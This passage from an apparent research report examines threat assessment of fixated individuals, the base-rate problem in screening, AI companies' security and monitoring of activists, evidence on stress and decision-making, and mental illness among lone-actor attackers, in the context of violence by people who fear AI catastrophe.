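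Local police took the shotgun the same afternoon. The family doctor told FTAC that the man blamed the mast for his daughter's cancer, had refused treatment for depression, and had lost touch with his daughter after his wife left and took her away. He had also lost his job. When a psychiatrist and a detective visited him the next morning, he was polite and promised not to hurt anyone. A local social worker could not see "what all the fuss was about". FTAC's staff still thought he was dangerous, partly because he had fantasised about killing and seemed to believe he had reached his last resort. They asked for an urgent psychiatric assessment, but that night he threw a stone through the MP's window.

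Police arrested him, and a hospital admitted him compulsorily and treated him for paranoid psychosis. It discharged him after a month because it was short of beds. He stopped taking his medication, went back to the MP's house and was hospitalised again. This time the treatment plan covered his anger and isolation as well as his illness, and a social worker later helped with his debts. Six months after he left hospital, he had part-time work, saw his daughter regularly and was on speaking terms with his wife.

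FTAC's staff chose this case themselves, so it doesn't show how often cases end this well. They did include one of their own mistakes. They had thought his claims to be a former special forces soldier, police officer and lawyer were probably delusions, but all three were true.

A similar team in California could have taken reports from Sam Kirchner's friends after he renounced non-violence. A nurse could have visited him while a detective checked whether he had a weapon. The team would probably also have worried about his expulsion from Stop AI. James and colleagues count the loss of friends, work and status as a separate risk, because it makes a person more desperate and leaves fewer people to restrain him.

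### What FTAC has achieved

In a study of 100 cases that FTAC had rated as moderate or high concern, 86 people had a psychotic illness. After FTAC stepped in, hospitals admitted 57 people, 53 of them compulsorily, and community mental health teams took on another 26. Police arrested and prosecuted two. By the end of the study, FTAC had lowered its rating to low concern in 80 cases, although its staff were assessing their own work.

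Psychiatric services had already treated 81 of the 100, and 49 were still nominally patients. Doctors often didn't know what these people had been writing to politicians, or thought it was harmless, so FTAC often helped most by telling the doctors what the police knew. According to his lawyer, Moreno-Gama was seeing a psychiatrist by February 2026, but a psychiatrist has no ordinary way to learn what a patient has written on Discord or told a podcast host.

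*Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment and Management Unit* (James and Farnham, 2016) used police and health records to follow 100 consecutive cases. In the year after FTAC intervened, these people sent 42% fewer worrying letters and messages than in the year before, and made 77% fewer unwanted approaches. Between the two years before and the two years after, the reductions were 47% and 68%. Police also had to stop these people or respond to calls about them less often.

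These counts are better evidence than the staff's own ratings, but the study compared people only with their own past. People usually come to FTAC's attention when their behaviour is at its worst, so some would have calmed down without it. Being locked in a hospital would also reduce someone's visits to palaces, even if their intentions hadn't changed. The study measured letters, visits and police call-outs because attacks are far too rare to count in a sample of 100.

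It is also unclear how well the model would work for people who fear an AI catastrophe. FTAC does not assess members of protest groups, so Kirchner might have fallen outside its remit until Stop AI expelled him. James and colleagues say that mental illness is much less common among lone-actor terrorists than among the people FTAC usually sees, so treatment would resolve fewer of their cases. Even at FTAC, the share of cases ending in hospital fell to about 35% once the unit had worked through an early pool of obviously psychotic people. The unit also relied on strict gun licensing, a national register of family doctors and a law that allowed compulsory treatment for a patient's own health, most of which a Californian team would lack.

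Police in several countries have nevertheless extended the model to people who might commit lone-actor violence over a grievance, according to Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020), in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*. This wider scope could cover someone like Moreno-Gama, if a report about him reached the unit.

### Why screening a whole community fails

It might seem safer to look for dangerous people before anyone reports them. Suppose that a community has 10,000 members, of whom 2 would attack somebody. A screening test catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It produces

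2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms

9,998 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 280 is correct. Investigators would have to look into about 500 harmless people to find the two dangerous ones, and might still miss one of them. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in 5,500. James and colleagues imagine a camera that recognises dangerous people with 99% accuracy. In a city where one person in 10,000 is dangerous, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, and they add that no real assessment tool comes close to 99% accuracy.

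Now suppose that assessors wait for reports of threatening conduct, then apply the same test to the 100 people reported, who include both attackers. It still produces 1.8 true alarms but only about 5 false ones, so more than a quarter of its alarms are correct. The test is as accurate as before, but attackers are much more common in the group being tested.

This is why threat assessment starts from conduct, such as making threats, trying to get a weapon or repeatedly turning up uninvited. Looking for people who believe AI will probably kill everyone wouldn't narrow the search much, since almost all of them are peaceful. Nor would looking for people with mental illness. James and colleagues put the share of people with psychotic illnesses at nearly 1%, which would be almost 100 members of this imaginary community. Assessors also need to be careful with the word "fixated", because one who finds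 the forecast absurd might think anyone who constantly talks about it is irrational, even though Geoffrey Hinton also takes the danger seriously.

Starting from conduct misses an attacker who shows no warning signs. Even with reports, prediction is not easy. Barry-Walsh and colleagues call identifying the people who will go on to commit serious violence a "hopeless task", and recommend reducing the risk across the whole group they come from. Doctors similarly treat high blood pressure without knowing which patients would otherwise have had heart attacks. FTAC might arrange treatment for one person's delusions, remove another's gun and help a third with a drinking problem.

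Most people in such a group would never have attacked anyone, so the plan should benefit them too. FTAC's staff found that intervening in low-concern cases can raise the risk. They take no further action in these cases, which make up more than half of all referrals. A community that reported every bleak remark could therefore make some of its members more dangerous.

### What companies and police have done

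AI companies have mostly responded by protecting their buildings and executives. Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* reports that an internal message during OpenAI's November 2025 lockdown warned that the Stop AI activist in question had previously visited its premises.

Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) found records of San Francisco police responding to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their investigation, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, appeared in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026. On 15 April, five days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". He also said he needed to warn someone, so he may have been passing on a fear rather than making a threat. Nobody was hurt, and police made no arrest. The same month, the job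 applicant allegedly made an online threat against employees' children.

Security firms describe a sharp rise in such incidents. Liferaft, a security intelligence company, found that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026 (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). A manager at another security firm told the Taipei Times (2026) of "a clear uptick". Both firms benefit when executives feel unsafe, and Liferaft's figure includes threats against data centres, which are often unrelated to fears of extinction.

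In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.75 million on security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million for his sister Daniela, the company's president. The total, about $4 million, is about thirteen times the $300,000 that a forum post proposed for mental health support across the whole field. Meta spent $25.1 million on security for Mark Zuckerberg, including private flights. The comparison with mental health support is imperfect because bodyguards deal with every kind of threat, including threats from people who know nothing about AI safety.

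Bodyguards also protect very few people. James and colleagues quote a 1989 report to the US National Institute of Justice, which concluded that when a mentally ill person pursues a well-guarded public figure, the people most at risk are the pursuer's relatives and neighbours. Kirchner allegedly hurt one person, Matthew Hall, a fellow campaigner whom no company's security budget would have covered.

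The companies also watch for threats in conversations with their AI models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff read them in context. Staff investigate the most serious cases further, and the company notifies police if somebody poses an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Human review matters because even if the automated systems wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000, they would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100 million users. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they seemed to need support.

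In August, Anthropic reported a user who told its Claude model that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. Anthropic banned his account but refused to show police the messages, citing internal policy. This gave him some privacy but kept the police from reading the remark in context, which might have helped them judge whether it was a joke or a threat.

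### Anthropic and the activists

On 9 September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called it a "pre-crime" approach. His evidence came mainly from job advertisements and a 2025 podcast in which two of Anthropic's security managers spoke with the head of Samdesk, a company that alerts clients to risks.

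One manager described a protest that the organisers had moved to an earlier time. Samdesk gave Anthropic an hour's notice, and the company changed an executive's route and used a hotel's service entrance to bring them in. Another manager said the aim was to become "predictive and preventative". A job advertisement from August 2026 was for an analyst to investigate threats including "terrorism, crime, activism" and the targeting of AI companies by foreign states.

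Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish article about the report, says in its summary that the company rejects the allegations. But in July Anthropic had told the Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The Journal also found that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police.

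That sounds like a success, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many of the people Anthropic tracked never did anything. The tracking might be well targeted, or it might produce hundreds of false alarms for each real threat.

The podcast is weak evidence of anything sinister. Taking an executive through a side door doesn't harm the protesters, and organisers usually want people to know when a protest starts. The advertisement is more worrying because it lists activism with terrorism and crime, and the passage Boguslaw quotes doesn't specify what an activist would have to do to be investigated. Peaceful campaigners have reason to ask whether Anthropic keeps files on them, though none of this establishes that it does.

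### Liberty and trust

Civil libertarians object that a company has a conflict of interest when it decides which of its critics are dangerous. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects that as AI companies "become more hated", they will face growing pressure to give police too many names. A harmless person on a company's list may never find out, and so never get the chance to challenge it. Boguslaw also fears that if the US government designated AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, AI companies would gain influence over whom federal agencies treat as a threat.

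Public threat assessment raises similar concerns. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2024) reports that "intensive surveillance" supports the management of fixated people under the FTAC model. In FTAC's study, more than half of the people were hospitalized against their will, and police prosecuted only two.

Defenders can answer that employees also have a right to go to work without fearing for their lives, and that a company would share the blame for an attack if it had ignored a credible threat. FTAC's psychiatrists don't take part in compulsory detention and leave that decision to other clinicians. The New Zealand Ministry of Health says that fixated people often suffer more than anyone else and deserve treatment.

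These are good reasons to follow up a threat, but they don't justify opening a file on someone for attending a demonstration. Companies also have a selfish reason to leave peaceful campaigners alone, since the base-rate calculation shows that hundreds of harmless names make dangerous people harder to find. A company could track only people who have made a threat, committed violence, tried to get a weapon or repeatedly made unwanted approaches, and let an outsider check that it follows this rule.

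Surveillance, like a strict ban on violent talk, may make people stop confiding in each other. This argument rests on common sense rather than measurement, but it is plausible because few people would admit to violent thoughts if they expected a company's security team to learn their names. Friends may also hesitate to report someone. Members of Stop AI called the police about Kirchner and warned the AI companies, but they might have waited if they had expected the companies to start watching all of them.

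Supporters of monitoring can reply that public threats and unwanted visits come to light even if nobody confides. Therapists also sometimes have to break confidentiality to protect others, and people still go to therapy. FTAC has a partial compromise in which nurses can see medical information but share it with their police colleagues only when that is in the public interest, such as to prevent serious harm. Even then, they pass on their conclusions and not the details in the file.

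A support service for people who fear an AI catastrophe could make a similar promise and explain the promise's limits before anyone starts talking. But if an AI company paid for the service while its security staff tracked activists, few of the people who most needed help would believe the promise.

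## What stress does to judgement in high-stakes work

The argument that welfare support can prevent violence depends on the claim that distress narrows the options people can see. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim for decades, mostly by studying acute stress, the short-term response of body and mind to a threat. The heart speeds up within seconds, and the hormone cortisol rises over the next few minutes and stays high for most of an hour. If people make much worse decisions during that hour, months of fear about AI could plausibly impair their judgement too.

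### Answering before seeing all the options

The psychologist Giora Keinan published the best-known experiment in 1987. He asked 101 students to solve multiple-choice analogies on a computer, such as "butter is to margarine as sugar is to what?" The students had to call up the possible answers one at a time, which let Keinan record how many they looked at and in what order. He told some of them that they might receive painful electric shocks during the task, though he never gave any.

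The threatened students more often answered before they had seen every option, even though the task had no time limit, and they jumped between options in a less orderly way. Students who searched in a more orderly way tended to get more answers right. It made no difference whether the threatened students believed they could avoid the shocks.

This is close to what advocates of welfare support have in mind. But the students had a list that always included the right answer, and they only had to press a key to see it. A frightened campaigner has no such list and must first think of the options. Because a wrong analogy hurts nobody, the experiment also couldn't measure how harmful a bad choice was.

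### A small average effect

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 sets of experimental data, covering 1,829 people, in a 2016 meta-analysis of stress and decisions under uncertainty. In a typical experiment, some participants went through something unpleasant, such as giving a speech to stern judges, and then everyone played a gambling game. The stressed participants made slightly worse and riskier choices, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. If one stressed and one calm participant were picked at random, the stressed one would make the worse choices about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

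The effect of stress rose to 0.26 in games where chasing big rewards was a losing strategy, and it was almost zero in the others. So even in the games where stress made choices worse, many stressed people chose better than many calm ones.

Other experiments have found no harm. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) tested 120 people on two days, using ice-cold water as the stressor, and found no effect on how they took risks with money. Stress doesn't seem to make people impatient either. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies in which people chose between a small sum now and a larger one later. The stressed participants were, if anything, slightly more patient, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction.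 A 2014 meta-analysis had found a clear link between stress and impatience, but it counted questionnaires about hardship as measures of stress, and impatient people may run into more hardship.

In one experiment, stress even improved decision-making. Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) gave 119 students a test of everyday decision-making in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*. The test covered skills such as knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and not being swayed by how a question is worded. Students who had just given a stressful speech scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the others. Their scores also varied more, so stress may have helped some students much more than others.

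Fear may affect judgement differently from stress in general. Across 68 samples with about 9,500 people, fear and anxiety were associated with taking fewer risks and judging dangers to be greater, with an average correlation of 0.22. That should make most frightened people cautious. The finding is less reassuring about someone who thinks AI will soon kill everyone, because doing nothing may look to them like the biggest risk.

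The best evidence that stress narrows the options people consider comes from simpler mental tasks. According to *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, stress impairs working memory (holding several things in mind at once) and cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of thinking). *Current Evidence on the Effects of Stress and Glucocorticoids on Decision-Making* (2025), a review of 26 studies, suggests that stress can speed up responses but lead to riskier choices on complicated problems. A person under acute stress may therefore find it harder to compare several plans or abandon one that isn't working, even if their appetite for risk hasn't changed.

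### Hope without time

In their 1977 book *Decision Making*, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann thought that whether pressure leads to panic depends on what a threatened person believes about their situation. Someone who hopes to find a good solution and believes there is time to look for it will usually search carefully. Someone who has given up hope will avoid the problem by putting it off, leaving it to others or inventing reasons not to worry. The danger arises when someone still hopes for a solution but believes there is too little time to find it. They search frantically and seize on the first plan that promises quick relief, as when people in a burning theatre all run for the same exit.

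Janis and Mann would expect someone with no hope at all to withdraw, which complicates the fear behind *Death and Desperation*, the forum post about lonely readers who see no options. They would worry more about someone who thinks the catastrophe can still be stopped, but only this month. Sam Kirchner's exasperation with his movement's slowness fits that description. Daniel Moreno-Gama's case fits it less well, because prosecutors say he planned for weeks, and panic is usually quicker.

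Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Janis and Mann also predicted that moderate stress would produce more careful decisions than low or high stress. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested this with executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. Only one of four measures of careful thinking, the number of alternatives considered, showed the pattern, and only weakly. Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas reported in 1997 that people who searched quickly and unsystematically did better on a simulated naval task than people who followed the careful procedure, so searching that way isn't always a mistake when the situation is changing by the second.

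The most informative recent experiment is reported in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025). Each of the 42 participants, mostly students, came to the laboratory twice, once for a mock job interview in front of unsmiling judges and once for a low-stress version of the same session. After each session, they solved 72 puzzles about packing a backpack. Each puzzle showed eight items with their weights and values, and participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination was valuable enough without being too heavy.

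Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* (2026) focused its analysis on the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose after the interview. On puzzles they finished in time, higher cortisol made no measurable difference. On puzzles where they used up all 40 seconds, a one-standard-deviation rise in cortisol was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 4.5 percentage points. People who were both stressed and out of time also answered more often that no solution existed. When there was a solution, stress and time pressure together reduced accuracy from 83% to 57%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

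Overlooking a way out because time is running out is very close to what advocates of welfare support describe. But the finding is tentative, because Doroc and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at their data. They also didn't control who ran out of time on which puzzle, and people are more likely to run out of time on puzzles they find hard. They are now trying to replicate the finding.

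If the finding holds up, a frightened person's sense that time is short may do more damage than the fear itself. It would then be worth asking people in distress how long they think they have, as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Falling back on habit

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that a threat makes groups and organisations, as well as individuals, take in less information and fall back on what they have practised most. In groups and organisations, a few people at the top also take more control. They based this argument on a review of other people's research, and much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. They also thought rigidity could help when a new threat resembles an old one, because the practised response may be the right one.

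Threat rigidity supports the link between stress and violence less strongly than it first appears to. The theory predicts that frightened people will do more of what they already do, perhaps long after it has stopped helping. An AI safety researcher would run another experiment, and a member of Stop AI would block another door. This may explain why so many of the people Spencer Greenberg surveyed couldn't switch off from work. But the theory gives no reason to expect a first attack by somebody with no history of violence, because that would be a break with habit.

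The prediction for groups is that they become more united and ignore dissent if they blame an outside enemy and expect to beat it. If they expect to lose, or blame themselves, they become less united and their leaders lose authority. In the weeks before Kirchner vanished, Stop AI replaced its leader and quarrelled over its message. That looks like a group that expects to lose, although its campaign was going better than ever.

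Large surveys have found that managers take more control during and after crises. Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis, in *Tightening the leash after a threat*, studied more than 20,000 managers in 36 countries and found that they supervised people more closely and made more of the decisions themselves after the 2008 financial crisis. *The pandemic that shocked managers across the world* (2024) describes the same change among almost 27,000 managers in 48 countries during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Close supervision may help at first, but *Taking the helm in dire straits*, a dissertation on leadership in crises, suggests that it increasingly harms people's performance and creativity once it becomes permanent.

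The results for small groups are less clear. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) told some of 78 students at a US Navy school to expect tear gas in the room while they worked. Each student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw a partner's answer, and could then change his own. The partner, actually a recording, was introduced as either a lieutenant, who outranked the student, or a seaman, whom the student outranked.

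| Partner's rank | Kept own answer after a disagreement, no threat | Kept own answer after a disagreement, tear gas expected |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the student's | 57% | 41% |
| Lower than the student's | 73% | 60% |

Under threat, all the students listened more, even the higher-ranking ones, which is evidence against the idea that threats concentrate control at the top. The patterns had no right answer, so this doesn't show that the students decided better. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* also found that control doesn't simply move to whoever is in charge. In 40 three-person teams facing a simulated crisis, members tended to name a competent expert as the most influential person, but the leader was more likely to dominate when the expert wasn't competent.

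However, *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies in which people who felt threatened during a disagreement held more firmly to their first opinions. This could fit with the tear-gas experiment if people look to their companions when the danger comes from outside, but defend their position when they feel threatened by the argument itself. A frightened person might then listen to a friend over dinner but not in a heated meeting.

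After four decades, researchers still can't say when threat-rigidity theory applies. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that many studies use the theory without keeping to its assumptions. They ask for clearer work on which kinds of threat produce rigidity and how its effects develop over time. Anyone applying the theory to a fear that lasts for years would first need to know how those effects develop.

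### Burnout and medical error

Studies of doctors provide evidence about longer strain in work where lives are at stake. In a 2022 BMJ paper, Alexander Hodkinson and colleagues combined 170 studies of burnout, covering almost 240,000 doctors. Burnout means exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged stress at work. In the 35 studies that covered patient safety, doctors with burnout had about twice the odds of being involved in an incident that harmed a patient or could have done so. If 10% of doctors without burnout were involved in such an incident in a given period, about 18% of those with burnout would be.

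That association is much stronger than any from the gambling games, but it may be weaker evidence about judgement than it seems. In many of the studies, doctors reported both their own burnout and their own errors, and an exhausted, self-critical doctor may count something as an error that a more cheerful colleague would soon forget. For example, Lu, Dresden and colleagues (2015) relied on questionnaires in *Impact of Burnout on Self-Reported Patient Care Among Emergency Physicians*, and only 77 of the 155 doctors they approached replied.

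The link between burnout and errors weakens when someone other than the physician counts the errors. *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* describes an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant link between burnout and safety outcomes in health records, and another review that found none in any of five studies of observed patient outcomes.

In a 2008 study, Amy Fahrenkopf and colleagues looked for medication errors by 123 trainee paediatricians rather than asking the trainees to report them. Trainees with burnout made errors at about the same rate as the others, but those with depression made them at about six times the rate of those without it. The study found only 45 errors, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Still, if depression rather than burnout impairs judgement, a support service that looks mainly for burnout will spend most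 of its effort on people whose judgement is sound.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Colin West and colleagues followed 184 trainee doctors and reported in 2006 that those who thought they had made a major error later became more burned out and more depressed. Those with more burnout were more likely to report an error in the following three months. An understaffed ward could cause both the burnout and the errors, and if so, counselling the doctors would not make patients safer.

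Reducing doctors' exhaustion is still worthwhile, but the evidence falls well short of showing that halving burnout would halve the number of errors.

### The Vincennes and Petrov

The best-known cases are military. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Crew members identified the airliner as a possible F-14 fighter. It did not answer their radio warnings, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles on the orders of its captain, Will Rogers, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

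The ship's own recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and apparently saw what they expected. They also had reason to fear waiting. A year earlier, another American ship, the USS Stark, had not fired in its own defence when an Iraqi jet attacked it, and 37 sailors were killed.

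Stress was only part of the situation. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. He had much the same information as Rogers, but his ship was not in a gun battle and he was not already expecting the second part of an attack.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced a comparable choice on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very tense. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

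Petrov later said he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He said he had been far from certain. How close the world came to war is disputed, since he could only report an attack and others would have had to decide on the response.

Petrov was surely as frightened as anyone on the Vincennes, so fear alone can't explain the crew's mistake. Both he and the crew had a clear idea of what an attack would look like. Petrov noticed that the alarm didn't match his idea, while the crew misread their data to fit theirs.

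The comparison is weak because both cases are famous for how they ended. If the five missiles had been real, people would cite Petrov as a man who froze. Two cases can't show how often stress distorts judgement, but they do show that some people under extreme pressure still check whether the story makes sense.

### What training achieves

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy paid for a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers redesigned displays and taught crews to volunteer information. They also developed stress-exposure training, which has three stages. Trainees first learn what stress does to people and what to expect in the task. They then practise specific skills, such as controlling their breathing or deciding which information to look at first. Finally, they do the real task under gradually increasing stress from noise, time limits or simulated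 emergencies.

The method grew out of stress inoculation, a therapy for anxious patients. In 1996, Teri Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies of stress inoculation with 1,837 participants in total. Training reduced anxiety about performing and improved performance. The correlation between training and performance was about 0.3, a moderate effect. This is larger than the average harm from stress in Starcke and Brand's analysis, but the two sets of studies measured very different things, so the effects can't be compared directly.

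Research on police officers is more relevant to decisions about hurting people. In 2012, Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had 36 police officers face video suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. When a small cannon could fire plastic bullets back at the officers, they more often shot suspects who were surrendering. They looked at the scene much as before, so they apparently had the same information but relied more on what they feared would happen. In another study, officers who had practised against opponents who fired back shot more accurately under pressure, and the benefit lasted at least four months. This improvement in aim doesn't show that the training would improve decisions about whether to shoot.

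Training like this depends on instructors knowing what the emergency will look like. Nobody can rehearse the approach of an AI catastrophe the way a crew rehearses an air attack. But some situations around a person in distress are predictable, such as a friend hearing them renounce non-violence or a moderator reading an ambiguous message about acting before midnight. Friends and moderators can practise what to say and whom to call. They may also be easier to train than the person in crisis, who might never come to a class.

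### From minutes to months

Laboratory stress usually lasts less than an hour, and its effects can change even within that time. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* reports that people's willingness to take risks depended on whether they were tested immediately, 20 minutes or 45 minutes after the stress began. Laboratory results may therefore not hold after eight months of stress. Shields and colleagues doubt that the benefits they found would carry over to chronic stress, which generally does more harm.

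There are far fewer experiments on stress that lasts for months. In 2012, José Miguel Soares and colleagues studied a dozen Portuguese medical students who had just finished months of preparation for a decisive exam. They were more likely than a dozen other students to keep choosing a reward after it had lost its value, which suggests they were acting from habit. Six weeks after the stress ended, their choices had returned to normal. The study is tiny, but it offers some hope that time off can restore judgement. It also suggests, again, that stress makes people fall back on habit rather than act suddenly and drastically.

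Those students knew the date of their exam and could forget about it afterwards. Doctors finish their shifts, and most eventually learn whether their patients recovered. A person who fears an AI catastrophe gets almost no such feedback. They can't conclude from another quiet month that they were wrong, or from a frightening new model that their plan would help. Petrov could wait for the ground radars to show whether missiles were coming, but someone in 2026 has no equivalent way to find out whether AI will kill everyone in 2028.

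Making a mistake is also different from deciding to harm someone. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose means to help the patient. Rogers meant to protect his crew, and would not have fired if he had known what the aircraft was. Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama knew whose house he was attacking and intended to kill that person. Stress might have affected his beliefs about what an attack would achieve, but that would be a different kind of error from misidentifying an aircraft.

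Economic games are a very mild test of whether stress makes people more willing to hurt others. In some, players can give up some of their own money to punish somebody who has treated them unfairly. *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 2,197 participants, found that, on average, acute stress did not make people less generous or more willing to punish. The players were risking small sums after a few minutes of stress, so the result can't show what months of fear might lead someone to do to a person they blame for an approaching AI catastrophe.

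## Whether distress leads to violence

Some researchers study why people attack others for a cause by looking back over the lives of those who did so or planned to. The most relevant cases are lone actors, who plan and carry out political violence without direction from a group. Ramón Spaaij found that lone actors carried out only 1.8% of terrorist attacks in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010, according to *Research Note*, a review of 109 sources by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder.

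If distress leads to violence, distress should be more common among lone actors than among people who share their beliefs but hurt nobody. Many studies describe only the attackers, so they cannot be used to test this.

### What other people knew

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone actors and found no common profile. Many were socially isolated, but in 82% of cases other people knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 79% they knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64%, relatives or friends knew that the person intended to commit or support terrorism. The attacks were rarely impulsive, so those who knew often had time to respond.

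The percentages depend on who counts as a lone actor and what counts as leakage. Gill and colleagues relied on news reports, and their sample included isolated pairs and people trained by a group, as *Bombing Alone*, Radicalisation Research's summary of the study, points out. The British defence institute RUSI (2016) found leakage in only 46% of its European cases, even though it counted hints of extreme views as well as of a plan. Religiously inspired attackers directed 45% of their leakage to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers. A British study using non-public data, *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, also found that the vast majority had shown a grievance and a growing intention to act.

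In *What can we learn from the life histories of lone wolves?*, Gill suggests that some people planning a secret attack talk about it to recruit others, while many do so because they want the public to understand the attack as political. Without a message, people might dismiss it as the act of a madman.

In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,108 people in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. Nearly 8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and 23% knew somebody with an extremist ideology. Attacks are so rare that very few of those threats can have led to one. But a stated plan is a much better reason to worry about other people's safety than somebody's despair, and friends can ask about it at once.

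### Mental illness among lone attackers

In *A False Dichotomy?* (2014), Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared the same 119 lone actors with a matched sample of terrorists who belonged to groups. They reported that about 32% of the lone actors had a history of mental illness, compared with about 3% of the group members. The odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher among the lone actors.

Other studies also found that mental disorder was more common among lone actors than among members of groups. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialist risk assessments of 143 convicted people. Under its broadest definition, which included neurodivergence and personality disorders, the rate was 57% among lone actors, 45% among people who attacked in pairs and 10% among members of groups. The Combating Terrorism Center at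 West Point also describes research in which rates of mental disorder fell as the number of accomplices rose, but warns that some samples were small.

Terrorist groups may turn away recruits who seem unwell or unreliable, which would lower the rate of mental illness inside groups and leave some of those people to act alone. The gap therefore doesn't mean that mental illness makes people 13 times as likely to attack. To find out whether illness raises the risk, researchers need to compare lone actors with the public.

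That comparison is much less dramatic. Kenyon and colleagues' review found that around 40% of lone actors have a mental illness, while 26% of the ordinary people surveyed by Clemmow and colleagues reported a diagnosed disorder. The methods differ, but if both figures are roughly right, people with a history of mental disorder are about one and a half times as likely as the average adult to become lone attackers. If one adult in a million attacks somebody, about one in 650,000 adults with such a history would.

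A factor can therefore be common among attackers and still be nearly useless for prediction, because many other people share it and attackers are extremely rare. Even a factor ten times as common among attackers as in the public would raise the chance that a person with it is an attacker to only one in 100,000.

Some mental illnesses may matter more than others. The review cites a study in which schizophrenia and delusional disorder were substantially more common among lone actors than in the general population. It also cites evidence that lone actors with a single cause, such as animal rights or abortion, had histories of mental illness more often than right-wing or al-Qaeda-inspired ones. An attacker who feared an AI catastrophe would probably be in the single-cause group. But mentally ill attackers often planned carefully and had understandable motives, so a diagnosis alone rarely explains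 what they did.

### When people use the label wrongly

After an attack, people often call the attacker mentally ill before any doctor has commented. The psychologist Andrew Silke, who has studied terrorism for decades, calls mental illness a "seductive explanation" that can hide more important causes. A presentation from the Australian National University warns against assuming that people with a mental disorder are irrational or incapable, and against treating one factor as the whole explanation.

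Even after long interviews, experts can disagree about whether an attacker is psychotic. In Norway, one pair of court-appointed psychiatrists diagnosed Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, with paranoid schizophrenia. A second pair found that he was not psychotic, and the court held him responsible. Commentators who have only read an accused person's forum posts are in a much worse position to judge, and may mistake an unusual belief for a delusion.

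Attributing an attack to the attacker's depression may also discourage other people who are depressed about AI from telling anyone how they feel. Yet depression is not linked, on average, to approval of political violence.

### Which factors go with violence

That figure comes from Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021). *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* combined 127 studies from democratic countries and looked separately at approval of political violence, willingness to use it, and actual use. The table gives some of the paper's average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A dash means the paper gave no average.

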